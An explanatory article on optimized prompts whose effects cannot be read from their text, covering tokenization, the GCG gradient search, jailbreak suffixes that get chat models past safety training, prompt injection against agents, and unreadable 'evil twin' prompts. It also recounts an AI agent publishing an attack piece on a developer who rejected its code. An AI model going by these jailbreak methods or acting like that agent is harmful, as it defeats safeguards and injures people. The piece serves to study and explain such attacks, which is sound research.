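# Optimized and adversarial prompts whose effects cannot be read from their text

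## What a prompt is to a language model, and what it means to read one

A large language model is a program that takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation, one small unit at a time. People usually write prompts in ordinary language, and the model usually does what a cooperative person would do after reading them. Reading a prompt is therefore a natural way to judge what it will do.

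People can misjudge a prompt's effect when they read it. The chat model Vicuna-7B gives nearly the same answer to "Describe the star formation process." as it does to "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", which is not a request in any language. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found the second string by automatic search. It still contains the words "of stars", but few people would guess that it reproduces the original prompt's effect more closely than "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which GPT-4 proposed after seeing 100 answers to the original prompt.

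Developers review prompts by reading them, and AI agents now store notes that later become part of their own prompts. It is therefore useful to know when reading a text tells you what it will make a model do. Here, a hidden effect is an influence on a model's behavior that a reader would not predict from the meaning of the text.

### From text to probabilities

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, and the model receives these instead of letters. Tokens are words, word pieces or symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Most tokenizers get that list by byte-pair encoding. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbors that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats. Common words tend to end up as one token and rare words as several.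 Vocabularies differ in size. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 32,768 entries for Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for gpt-oss.

The model then looks up a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each token. Google's Gemma 4 E4B has 262,144 vocabulary entries and vectors of 2,560 numbers, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which rewrites them. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so the vector at any position depends only on the tokens up to that point, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. The vector at the last position can therefore contain information from the whole prompt, and it determines the next token.

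To predict the next token, the model uses that last vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

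The model computes its output from the whole token sequence, and no step reduces the prompt to its meaning and discards the rest. The layers may well represent something close to meaning, because texts that mean the same thing tend to have similar continuations, and training therefore favors such representations. But nothing in the design forces two texts that a person would call equivalent to produce the same output.

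Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard models of this type, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. "Almost surely" refers to the random numbers from which training starts; someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical vectors. The team also compared 100,000 prompts in around 5 billion pairs and found no exceptions. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend the proof from internal vectors to output probabilities, though the proof assumes that computers do not round their numbers, and real ones do. The theorem means that the model does not discard the wording of a prompt, but it puts no lower limit on how much the wording changes the output. For many paraphrases,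 the change could be too small for anyone to notice.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) defines a language model as a function of token sequences, and the same visible text can correspond to several sequences. The word "cat" with the space before it can be one token, or a space and "cat", or a space, "c" and "at". A tokenizer always makes the same choice, but a researcher can give the model a different split without changing the visible text. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of random splits on 20 English benchmarks, where Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. Across 27 languages, Ghosh and Jyothi found average relative losses of 9.9% for Gemma-3-12B and 23.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

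Changing how text is split into tokens can also improve a model's accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, the way people place commas, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

These are fairly small models, and the better ones are mostly unaffected by the disturbance, which is decent evidence that they respond largely to the meaning of the text. Even careful reading could not detect the remaining effect, because the text on the screen is identical.

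### Measuring what a prompt does

Since the model's output is a set of probabilities, researchers can compare prompts without judging the answers by eye. The simplest comparison uses the log-odds of two possible answers, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a model gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2, the log-odds of "yes" is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If a reworded prompt gives each answer 0.5, the log-odds is 0, so the rewording has lowered it by about 1.39. When each answer is a single token, the log-odds equals the difference between the two tokens' scores before softmax.

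KL divergence compares two whole distributions. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of how much likelier P makes them than Q does. Take P as the 0.8 and 0.2 above and Q as 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 · ln 1.6 + 0.2 · ln 0.4, or about 0.19. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. The order matters too: with P and Q swapped, the same example gives 0.22.

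Melamed and colleagues apply this to entire answers. They sample answers to the ordinary prompt and measure how much less likely each is under the substitute. For the star-formation request, the unreadable string scores 4.4 and GPT-4's readable version scores 16.3. If the scores use natural logarithms, an answer to the original prompt is typically about 80 times less likely under the unreadable string and about 12 million times less likely under the readable one. These factors compound across tokens. In a 200-token answer, for example, they correspond to each token being on average about 2% less likely under the unreadable string and 8% less likely under the readable one.

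The measure is biased toward substitute prompts that produce the same answer in the same words. A readable paraphrase will score badly if it prompts an equally good explanation of how stars form but with a different opening or layout. So the comparison shows that the unreadable string imitates the original prompt's effect more closely, but not whether the paraphrase would serve a person asking about stars any worse.

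Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, regardless of the text's effect. It is calculated by averaging the natural logarithm of each token's probability given the tokens before it, flipping the sign, and raising e to the result. A text of four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Ordinary prose has a lower perplexity than gibberish. In a comparison by Hu and colleagues, plain-English prompts had a negative log-probability of 2.80, while strings from an automatic search had 11.70. If those are averages per token, the perplexities are about 16 and 120,000.

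### Ordinary prompts and soft prompts

An automatic search for a prompt tries to reduce a number called the loss, which is small when the model behaves as the searcher wants. To decide which way to move, the search can use the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes when each adjustable number changes slightly. Suppose a prompt consisted of a single number z, and the loss were (z − 3)². At z = 1 the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4, so raising z lowers the loss. Subtracting 0.1 times the gradient from z moves it to 1.4 and lowers the loss to 2.56. More such steps move z toward 3, where the loss is zero.

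Real tokens don't allow this. If the vocabulary had three tokens, with the values 1, 2.5 and 6, there would be no token at 1.4 or 3. The best choice would be 2.5, with a loss of 0.25, and a searcher would have to find it by trying tokens. A soft prompt removes this restriction because it is made of freely adjustable numerical vectors, which the searcher feeds to the model in place of token vectors. In this example, the searcher can reach exactly 3. Hu and colleagues mostly use soft prompts of 128 vectors. In a model with vectors as wide as Gemma 4 E4B's, that would be 327,680 adjustable numbers.

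The drawback is that a soft prompt is not text. Nobody can type it into a chat window, and using it requires access to the model's internals. There is also no obvious way to read it. According to Hu and colleagues, the researchers who introduced soft prompts tried replacing each vector with the nearest real token, and found that single tokens were often related to the task but the string as a whole was largely uninterpretable.

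Asking the model to put the prompt into words sometimes works better. Hu and colleagues trained soft prompts on number sequences written by a model instructed to love a particular animal. They then asked the same model to write out its prompt in words, and kept the wordings that best fit the number sequences. The result named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. A gradient search over real tokens, run on the same data, never produced a string that named it. Hu and colleagues warn that the wordings can contain invented content, but the result suggests that a prompt with no readable form can have a close equivalent in words.

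### Three ways that reading fails

A reader can misjudge a prompt's effect for three reasons, but can recognize only one of them by looking at the prompt.

An unreadable string, like the one about stars, makes no sense to a competent human reader, although a model responds to it consistently. A competent reader is one who knows the language or notation, so a paragraph of Finnish or a page of computer code is not unreadable in this sense. A reviewer can see at once that a string is unreadable, and a perplexity check will often flag it, but this doesn't tell the reviewer what the string does.

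Some prompts read normally but have effects unrelated to their meaning. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had one model write instructions for another while avoiding any vocabulary connected with the task, then kept and varied the ones that scored best. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Qwen3.5-27B reached 54.4% accuracy with the best of these instructions, compared with 41.1% for the best of seven standard general-purpose prompts. Gibberish versions did about as well, at 55.2%, so the meaning of the words can hardly explain the improvement.

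The same experiments also show that the category's boundary can be unclear. Batorski and colleagues steered models toward answer A with prompts built on themes of coming first. Gibberish was much weaker in three of the four models, so the prompts' meaning probably contributed to the effect. The digit-grouping result is a clearer example of an effect that cannot be read from the text, but it arises only when someone controls the tokens directly.

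In the remaining case, a prompt affects the model through its meaning, but readers misjudge the consequences. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler. An update had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The lines that xAI later blamed are plain English. They include an instruction to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and another to reflect the tone of the post being answered. xAI had the full text and already knew about the bad behavior, but it did not find the cause by reading alone. In the statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the company describes running "multiple ablations and experiments" to find these lines. An ablation is a test that removes a part to see what changes.

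That is xAI's own account. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* calls it a flimsy excuse and points instead to Musk's political aims for the model. Both explanations could be partly right. The same lines might have been harmless in a model with different training, which is another reason the text alone was a poor guide to their effect.

Something similar happened in 2026, when an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking a software developer who had turned down its code. The agent's operator later released the file that described its personality, which the agent was free to edit. The file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but also not to "be an asshole". In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the developer finds the file remarkable for "how unremarkable it is", and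 puts the odds that the agent acted without direction at 75%. Some lines look like possible causes now that the outcome is known, but nobody ran the agent again without them to check. A reviewer who read the file before the article appeared would have had little reason to question any of them.

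## How gradient search finds unreadable strings that steer a model

Researchers usually find an unreadable string by choosing an output and then searching for a prompt that produces it. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which has become the standard method, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They designed it to make chat models answer requests they normally refuse, but it works with any output. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), for example, used a version of GCG to find prompts that make a model produce ordinary sentences.

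### What the search minimizes

Suppose a researcher wants a model to reply "The bus leaves at noon." The search looks for a prompt with a low loss, defined as

L(prompt) = −ln p(target | prompt) = −Σ ln p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the target. If a target has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, its probability is 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. If the model were certain to produce the target, the loss would be 0. The model itself stays fixed during the search. It doesn't even have to write an answer, because a single pass over the prompt and the target together gives the probability of every target token.

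Ordinary gradient descent can't lower this loss directly, because it makes small changes and a token can only be replaced with another whole token. A researcher could optimize a soft prompt and then replace each vector with a nearby token's vector, but each replacement changes the input, and the errors can add up over 20 positions.

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with two older methods, PEZ and GBDA, which both search for a string of tokens by adjusting continuous values. Each method had to make Vicuna-7B output 100 given strings word for word. GCG succeeded on 88 of them, while PEZ and GBDA succeeded on none. Zou and colleagues also remark that soft prompts that attack a model are easy to build, so the hard part seems to be converting vectors back to tokens.

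### One step of GCG

GCG works with real tokens throughout and changes one at a time. It starts from a filler, such as 20 exclamation marks, and repeats these operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every position in the prompt.
2. For each position, shortlist the tokens that the gradient suggests would lower the loss most.
3. Draw a random sample of single swaps from the shortlists.
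4. Run the model on each changed prompt to get its exact loss.
5. Keep the swap with the lowest loss.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains how a token can have a gradient. Looking up a token's vector in a table has no gradient, but a program can get the same vector by writing the token as a list, with a 1 in that token's place and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and multiplying the list by the table. Multiplication has a gradient, which gives one number per vocabulary token at each position. Each number estimates how the loss would change if the program mixed in a little of that token.

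In the main experiments by Zou and colleagues, the prompt had 20 adjustable tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 640,000 single swaps were possible at each step. Shortlists of 256 entries for each position cut these to 5,120, and the program tested 512 of them. A run of 500 steps therefore tested 256,000 prompts, less than half the number of swaps possible at any one step.

A toy model shows how a step works. Its vocabulary has six tokens, each with a single number as its vector: "fork" is −2, "salt" −1, "jar" 0, "bell" 1, "lamp" 2 and "wave" 3. The goal is to find a two-token prompt that makes the model answer "Tuesday". The model adds the first token's number to twice the second's to get z, and the log-odds of "Tuesday" against all other answers are 2 − (z − 3)². The search starts from "bell jar", where z is 1 and the log-odds are −2, so "Tuesday" has a probability of 12% and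 the loss is 2.13.

The gradient at this point is −3.52 for the first token's number and −7.05 for the second's. Larger numbers look better in both positions, so with two entries per shortlist, GCG shortlists "lamp" and "wave" for each. Multiplying the gradient by the size of the jump gives an estimated loss for every swap, which the exact loss can then confirm or contradict:

| Prompt after the swap | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
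|---|---|---|
| bell wave | −19.01 | 14.00 |
| bell lamp | −11.97 | 2.13 |
| wave jar | −4.92 | 0.13 |
| lamp jar | −1.40 | 0.31 |

Suppose the random sample contains every swap except "bell lamp". GCG keeps "wave jar", which raises the probability of "Tuesday" from 12% to 88%. A search that used the gradient alone would have picked "bell wave", which lowers that probability to less than one in a million.

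All four estimates are impossible, since a negative loss would require a probability above 1. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current prompt, and the estimate extends that slope in a straight line. A swap changes the prompt enough that the true loss may curve back up. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to propose swaps and chooses among them by computing the exact loss. The proposals can still miss good options, as here, where the shortlists left out "bell bell", which has the same loss as "wave jar".

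The toy loss was designed to curve sharply, but the gradient can be a poor guide in real models too. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tried to make Qwen3-4B, acting as an agent, follow instructions planted in the data it was reading. Standard GCG succeeded in about 25% of attempts, while an otherwise identical version that proposed swaps at random succeeded in about 33%. In that setting, at least, testing many candidates mattered more than using the gradient to propose them.

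### Why the results look like gibberish

The loss depends only on the probability of the target. GCG therefore does not favor a sentence over a jumble of word pieces that gives the target the same probability, and there are vastly more jumbles than sentences.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, strings of 20 tokens. If ordinary prose has a perplexity of 20, equivalent to 20 options per token, about 20²⁰, or 10²⁶, of those strings are typical prose, which is roughly one in 10⁶⁴. These figures are illustrative, and the exact values depend on the tokenizer and on what counts as prose. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives vocabulary sizes of 30,000 to 150,000 tokens, and the largest would allow about 10¹⁰³ strings of 20 tokens.

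The count means that a search that ignores readability is very unlikely to end on readable text. Changing one token at a time makes this even less likely, because a path from exclamation marks to a grammatical sentence passes through many strings that are neither. Readable prompts with the same effect aren't necessarily rare or hard to write, since for many targets a person could just ask the model to say the target sentence.

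Researchers can make readability part of the objective. Cardoso and colleagues work on feature visualization, the search for text that strongly activates a chosen direction inside a model, to learn what that direction represents. They describe an earlier method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, that subtracts a penalty for improbable text from the activation and keeps a set of prompts with different penalty weights. These prompts range from fluent ones with weak activation to garbled ones with strong activation.

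### From triggers to jailbreak suffixes

The main parts of GCG are older than chat models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short sequences that would push a model toward one prediction whatever text they were added to. They guided the search with the gradient averaged over batches of examples. One target was a small model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. For this model, they excluded words that express a feeling, which ruled out obvious triggers such as "terrible". Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

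Some triggers were readable words with effects that few people would have guessed. Another of their models predicted whether one sentence followed from another, and adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence made it label 99.43% of the true inferences as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues traced such triggers to known biases in the training data, which the model had learned as shortcuts.

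Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used a similar search to make a model perform a useful task. They had RoBERTa, a model that predicts missing words, classify film reviews as positive or negative by filling in a blank after each review. With the string "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank, accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 85.2% for the handwritten prompt "this movie was". Some of the gain may come from the answer words, because AutoPrompt also chose which words in the blank would count as positive or negative, while the handwritten version used only "fantastic" and "terrible".

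AutoPrompt, which preceded GCG, also used a gradient to shortlist token swaps and an exact calculation to pick the best one. But it chose one position at each step and compared swaps only there, while GCG compares swaps across the whole prompt. Zou and colleagues report that, with the same number of swaps tested per step, the success rate at making the model produce an exact string rose from 25% with AutoPrompt to 88% with GCG on Vicuna-7B, and from 3% to 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

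They also used GCG to find jailbreak suffixes, which are strings added to a request so that a model answers what it was trained to refuse. They optimized the suffixes to make the model begin by agreeing to the request, since a model that starts by agreeing often continues to comply. A single suffix, found using 25 harmful requests, worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes found on small open models also worked on some commercial models of the time. At least one of several suffixes succeeded for about 87% of requests to GPT-3.5 and around half of those to GPT-4, but for only 2% of those to Claude 2. Zou and colleagues note that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why its suffixes worked so well on OpenAI's models.

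### Making models produce ordinary sentences

Jailbreak experiments test both whether a string can control a model's output and whether it can get around safety training. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) separated these questions by using mostly harmless targets. (This is James Zou, not Andy Zou, who led the work on GCG.) One of its strings for Vicuna-7B was "ManagerWriter prayerellystdout Theirro Illme thank dichelfAN uniqueNEW announaching product and seek". The model replied with the exact target, "Your help in announcing this unique new product would be greatly appreciated", and then continued with similar text.

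Cherepanova and Zou took 200 targets from each of four sources: the openings of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, the first sentences of corporate emails, and a collection of harmful statements that Zou and colleagues had compiled. They ran GCG for 1,000 steps on prompts of 20 tokens, with Vicuna and Llama 2 chat models in two sizes. A string counted as successful if the model's reply contained the target word for word. The success rates were:

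| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails | Harmful statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

These rates are high for such a strict test, but the search took roughly 100 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics chip, for one model and one source, or about half an hour per target.

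The search succeeded much more often with short targets. For targets of up to 10 tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B, but for targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% and 10%, respectively. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the string mainly influences the first few tokens of the answer, after which each new token depends increasingly on the answer so far. The strict test probably contributes to the drop as well, since a longer target gives the model more chances to get a word wrong.

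Predictable targets also seem to be easier, though the evidence is less direct. The search did better on sources whose targets had lower average perplexity, but there were only four sources, and Cherepanova and Zou found no clear trend among individual targets. Their test with random tokens as targets is more convincing, because the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. They also tried 60 sentences about Harry Potter, and the search succeeded for 66% of them on Llama-2-7B but only 36% on a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books, where the sentences were less probable to begin with. So a string apparently can't make a model produce just any text, and its success depends on how likely the model already was to produce the target.

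Most surprisingly, harmful statements were easier to produce than any of the harmless texts in all four models. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that safety training does not cover inputs so unlike ordinary language. That seems right, because training that protected the models against these strings should have made harmful statements the hardest to produce. But the rates don't adjust for the length or predictability of the targets, and the harmful statements were among the more predictable ones, so the table is weak evidence that harmful content is inherently easier to elicit.

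For comparison, Cherepanova and Zou also gave the models a plain request to repeat each target sentence. On the Wikipedia targets, Llama-2-7B gave a typical target token a probability of about 55% after the unreadable string, but only 15% after the plain request. For Vicuna-7B, the probability was 77% after the string and 91% after the request. Llama 2 may have scored badly on the plain request because it tends to begin with a polite phrase before repeating the sentence, which would make the first word of the target improbable. In that case, the string would be better at producing the exact text but not at conveying the request.

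The strings were about as improbable as random sequences of tokens, but they were not arbitrary. On average, about 2 of the 20 tokens also occurred in the target, although strings with more of these shared tokens were not noticeably more likely to succeed. Many strings for Wikipedia sentences contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although neither word appeared in any of the targets. These words apparently helped because naming a source makes text in its style more likely, and a human prompt writer might name the source for the same reason.

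Small edits usually break the strings. When Cherepanova and Zou removed or replaced one token at random, more than 70% of the working strings failed, and after two such changes more than 90% did. Reordering four tokens broke over 95%. Removing the punctuation broke 97%, perhaps because it often deletes several tokens at once. Melamed and colleagues likewise found that their strings depended on nearly all of their tokens, more so than ordinary prompts did. GCG computes its loss only for the exact string, so the search doesn't favor strings that would survive an edit.

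### Gradient-found suffixes on newer models

Since 2023, GCG has generally done worse on larger and newer models. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), Tan, Li and colleagues at the company Hydrox AI ran it directly on three open models with a standard set of harmful requests. It succeeded on 62.6% of requests to a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% for one with a billion, and 4.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They attribute the decline to model size. But the models also differ in developer and training, and the search tested less than a tenth as many prompts as Zou and colleagues' did, so a longer search might well have succeeded more often.

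Ehghaghi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing three sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5. Within ten steps, GCG succeeded for 99% of requests at 0.5 billion parameters, 81% at 3 billion and 73% at 7 billion. Reaching a 50% success rate took 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. Much of that increase comes from running a model with 14 times as many parameters, rather than from the search becoming harder.

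Safety training did not reliably protect models against GCG. The same team found that GCG succeeded for 36% of requests to Qwen3-4B but 67% of requests to a version with extra safety training. That version was harder to attack with readable prompts, which suggests that the extra training prepared it for attacks a person might write but left it more exposed to GCG. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it's hard to say how general the effect is.

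The success rates in these studies also depend on how success is judged. For the smallest model, Tan and colleagues got 93.3% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 62.6% when they counted only replies that GPT-4o judged harmful. Differences between studies can easily be smaller than this gap.

Gradient search needs access to a model's internals, so researchers usually test commercial models with strings found on an open model. When Hofer and colleagues tried this with strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, success rates were below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in about 24% of attempts, while readable instructions that another language model wrote and revised succeeded in about 45%, so an attacker today would usually do better with readable text.

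The low success rates on commercial models mean that strings from one small model rarely work there. Other strings that work may still exist, but nobody outside the companies can run the search on the models themselves to find out. Among open models, the fall in GCG's success is partly due to the method's limits. *SALSA* (2026) reports a 100% success rate on three recent models of up to 32 billion parameters, using suffixes drawn from a distribution learned from earlier ones.

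## Unreadable strings that do the work of an ordinary prompt

A gradient search usually optimizes a string to produce one fixed sentence, but an ordinary prompt can lead to many answers, some more likely than others. To replace the prompt, a string would have to produce the same answers in about the same proportions. A 2022 dispute over an image generator raised the question of whether models respond to gibberish in this way.

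### The vocabulary of DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 is an OpenAI model that turns written descriptions into pictures. It was bad at drawing text, so the captions in its pictures often looked like gibberish. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, used some of these captions as prompts. A picture of two farmers talking about vegetables contained "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". The first produced pictures of vegetables and the second produced pictures of birds. Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers might be discussing birds that were interfering with their vegetables, and concluded that the model seemed to have a hidden vocabulary.

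The researchers acknowledged that most of the vocabulary was unreliable. A phrase that seemed to mean "bugs" produced bugs or pests in about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest. Many captions led to random pictures, and finding ones that worked took a lot of trial and error. IFLScience reported that the research analyst Benjamin Hilton repeated one of the tests, with two whales talking about food, and got "Evve waeles", which he took to be nonsense or a corruption of "whales". Adding "3D render" to some other phrases changed what they produced. But Hilton got birds from "Apoploe vesrreaitais" every time, so at least that phrase needs an explanation.

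Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, proposed an explanation based on tokens. The made-up phrase contains the tokens that begin the Latin names of two bird families, Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weavers). The model may have learned to associate those tokens with birds. Millière offers this as a possible and perhaps partial cause, and did not test it on the phrase itself.

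He did show that made-up words can work this way. "Uccoisegeljaros", which he assembled from pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, produced images of birds. "Woldenbüchel", which contains no real words, produced views of what looked like a German or Austrian village. "Farpapmaripterling" produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini, a separate model with a different tokenizer. A person who knew the languages could probably guess some of these meanings, so "hidden vocabulary" is a misleading name for these words.

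### Searching for an evil twin

Daras and Dimakis could only use gibberish that the model drew. Melamed and colleagues instead started from an ordinary prompt and searched for a string with the same effect, which they called its evil twin. They had the model write 100 answers to the ordinary prompt, then looked for the string that made those answers most likely.

This search minimizes an estimate of the KL divergence between the two prompts. Write P(d | original) for the probability that the model gives answer d to the ordinary prompt, and P(d | s) for its probability after a candidate string s. The divergence is the average of

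ln P(d | original) − ln P(d | s)

over answers drawn from the ordinary prompt. Nobody can average over every possible answer, but the average over n sampled answers d₁, …, dₙ is an estimate that improves as n grows:

(1/n) Σ ln P(dᵢ | original) − (1/n) Σ ln P(dᵢ | s).

The first sum does not contain s, so it is the same for every string the search tries. The string that minimizes the whole estimate therefore also minimizes −Σ ln P(dᵢ | s). Since a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, this string maximizes the product of the answers' probabilities. Statisticians call this method maximum likelihood.

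Suppose a prompt makes a model answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and that ten samples contain eight "yes" and two "no". String A gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, and string B gives it 0.5. The average of −ln P over the samples is 0.526 for A and 0.693 for B, so A is the better match. The true divergences are 0.026 and 0.193. Each is 0.500 lower than the corresponding average, and this difference is the constant that the search leaves out.

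The loss is the one GCG uses for a single target sentence, summed over 100 targets, so GCG can minimize it with almost no changes.

The result can only be an approximate twin, since in theory two different prompts almost surely give different output probabilities. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover random prompts of fewer than four tokens from a very small model's output. They recovered the exact prompt 17% of the time from 100 tokens of output text, and 94% of the time when they also had the model's full probabilities for each of those tokens. Text alone is often consistent with several candidate prompts, and the evil-twin search uses only text generated from the original prompt, though it uses a hundred samples.

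### How the twins compare with readable guesses

Melamed and colleagues drew 100 prompts at random from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training chat models, and searched for their twins on Vicuna-7B. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the sampled answers and asked what prompt could have produced them. Two of the results, with their divergence from the original prompt, were:

| Ordinary prompt | GPT-4's guess | Evil twin |
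|---|---|---|
| Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI. | What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI? (14.0) | True□ Hay jy problem которы vil causedә To use zou AI (4.3) |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? (19.4) | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno (3.7) |

The box stands for a non-printing character. In both cases, the twin imitates the original much more closely than the readable guess does.

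When the search started from arbitrary tokens, its string beat GPT-4's guess on 54% of the 100 prompts, which is little better than a tie. Starting from GPT-4's guess raised that to 92%. Most of the advantage therefore comes from editing a readable prompt, and those edits leave many of its words in place.

GPT-4 was also a weak baseline. Melamed and colleagues asked it for five brief prompts and picked one at random, without scoring the five or letting GPT-4 revise them. The prompts varied widely in quality. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", three of them scored 28.3, 12.3 and 6.3, where lower is better. The best of these scored better than the string that a full gradient search found from arbitrary tokens, which scored 7.5. For a question about the meaning of a quotation, GPT-4's prompt scored 1.2, and the search returned it unchanged. A fairer comparison would have let a person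 or a model revise readable prompts using the scores, for as many attempts as GCG had.

### Transfer to other models

The twins also worked on models the search had not used. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 strings from Vicuna-7B to 13 other models and had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 3, how well each reply answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 of the strings, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Each of the other models got the top rating for more than half of the strings.

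Vicuna-7B itself got the top rating for 71. It would be odd for Gemini Pro to do better if the strings relied on quirks of Vicuna. The ratings make more sense if Gemini Pro was good at inferring the topic of a garbled request. They are also a much looser measure than the KL divergence, since any good answer to the original prompt gets a 3, however it is worded. A reply asking what the user meant would get a low rating, which might account for some of Haiku's failures.

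A separate test by Melamed and colleagues is less exposed to this problem, because its searches started from arbitrary tokens and it measured the divergence directly. It used Pythia, a family of models that differ only in size. Strings moved between the largest and smallest models did considerably worse than the receiving model's own strings, and the direction made only a modest difference. On the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, strings from the smallest had an average divergence of 28.5, 44% worse than the 19.7 for the model's own strings. On the smallest model, strings from the largest were 35% worse than its own. Melamed and colleagues instead report that strings transfer very well from large models to small ones and worse from small to large. They based this on how much each string's divergence changed between models, which is less informative than comparing different strings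 on the same model. The larger models had higher divergences even for their own strings, and this makes transfer to them look worse.

### Are the strings really unreadable?

A patient reader can work out a fair amount of the meaning of many of these twins. The soil string contains "aerate", "soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess left out "two" and added a mention of a garden, so the string arguably preserves the original meaning better than the guess does. A twin for a prompt about a car-sharing service contains the phrase "data model for a driver on a car".

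Strings from searches that started with arbitrary tokens are harder to read, but some still contain clues. The string for the question about atomic weapons includes "nuclear", "Cuando" (Spanish for "when") and most of a Russian word for "use". A reader who knows some Spanish and Russian could guess the topic and perhaps even the question. Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that human experts could reliably pick out the most influential tokens in such strings, at least after the fact.

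Garbled prompts can also work without any search. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that models frequently produced valid translations even after so many random typing errors were added to the requests that "translate" and the words around it became illegible. Sometimes the models asked for clarification instead. The names of the two languages and the sentence to translate were still legible, and this was apparently enough.

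The evil twins therefore don't support the idea that models have a private language unrelated to ours. They show that a string no person would write can closely reproduce a prompt's effect, usually more closely than a quick paraphrase does. A reader can often predict the topic of the answers from the words that are still readable, but not how closely the string's effect matches the original prompt's. The garbled parts contribute to this match, since the twins depend on nearly all of their tokens.

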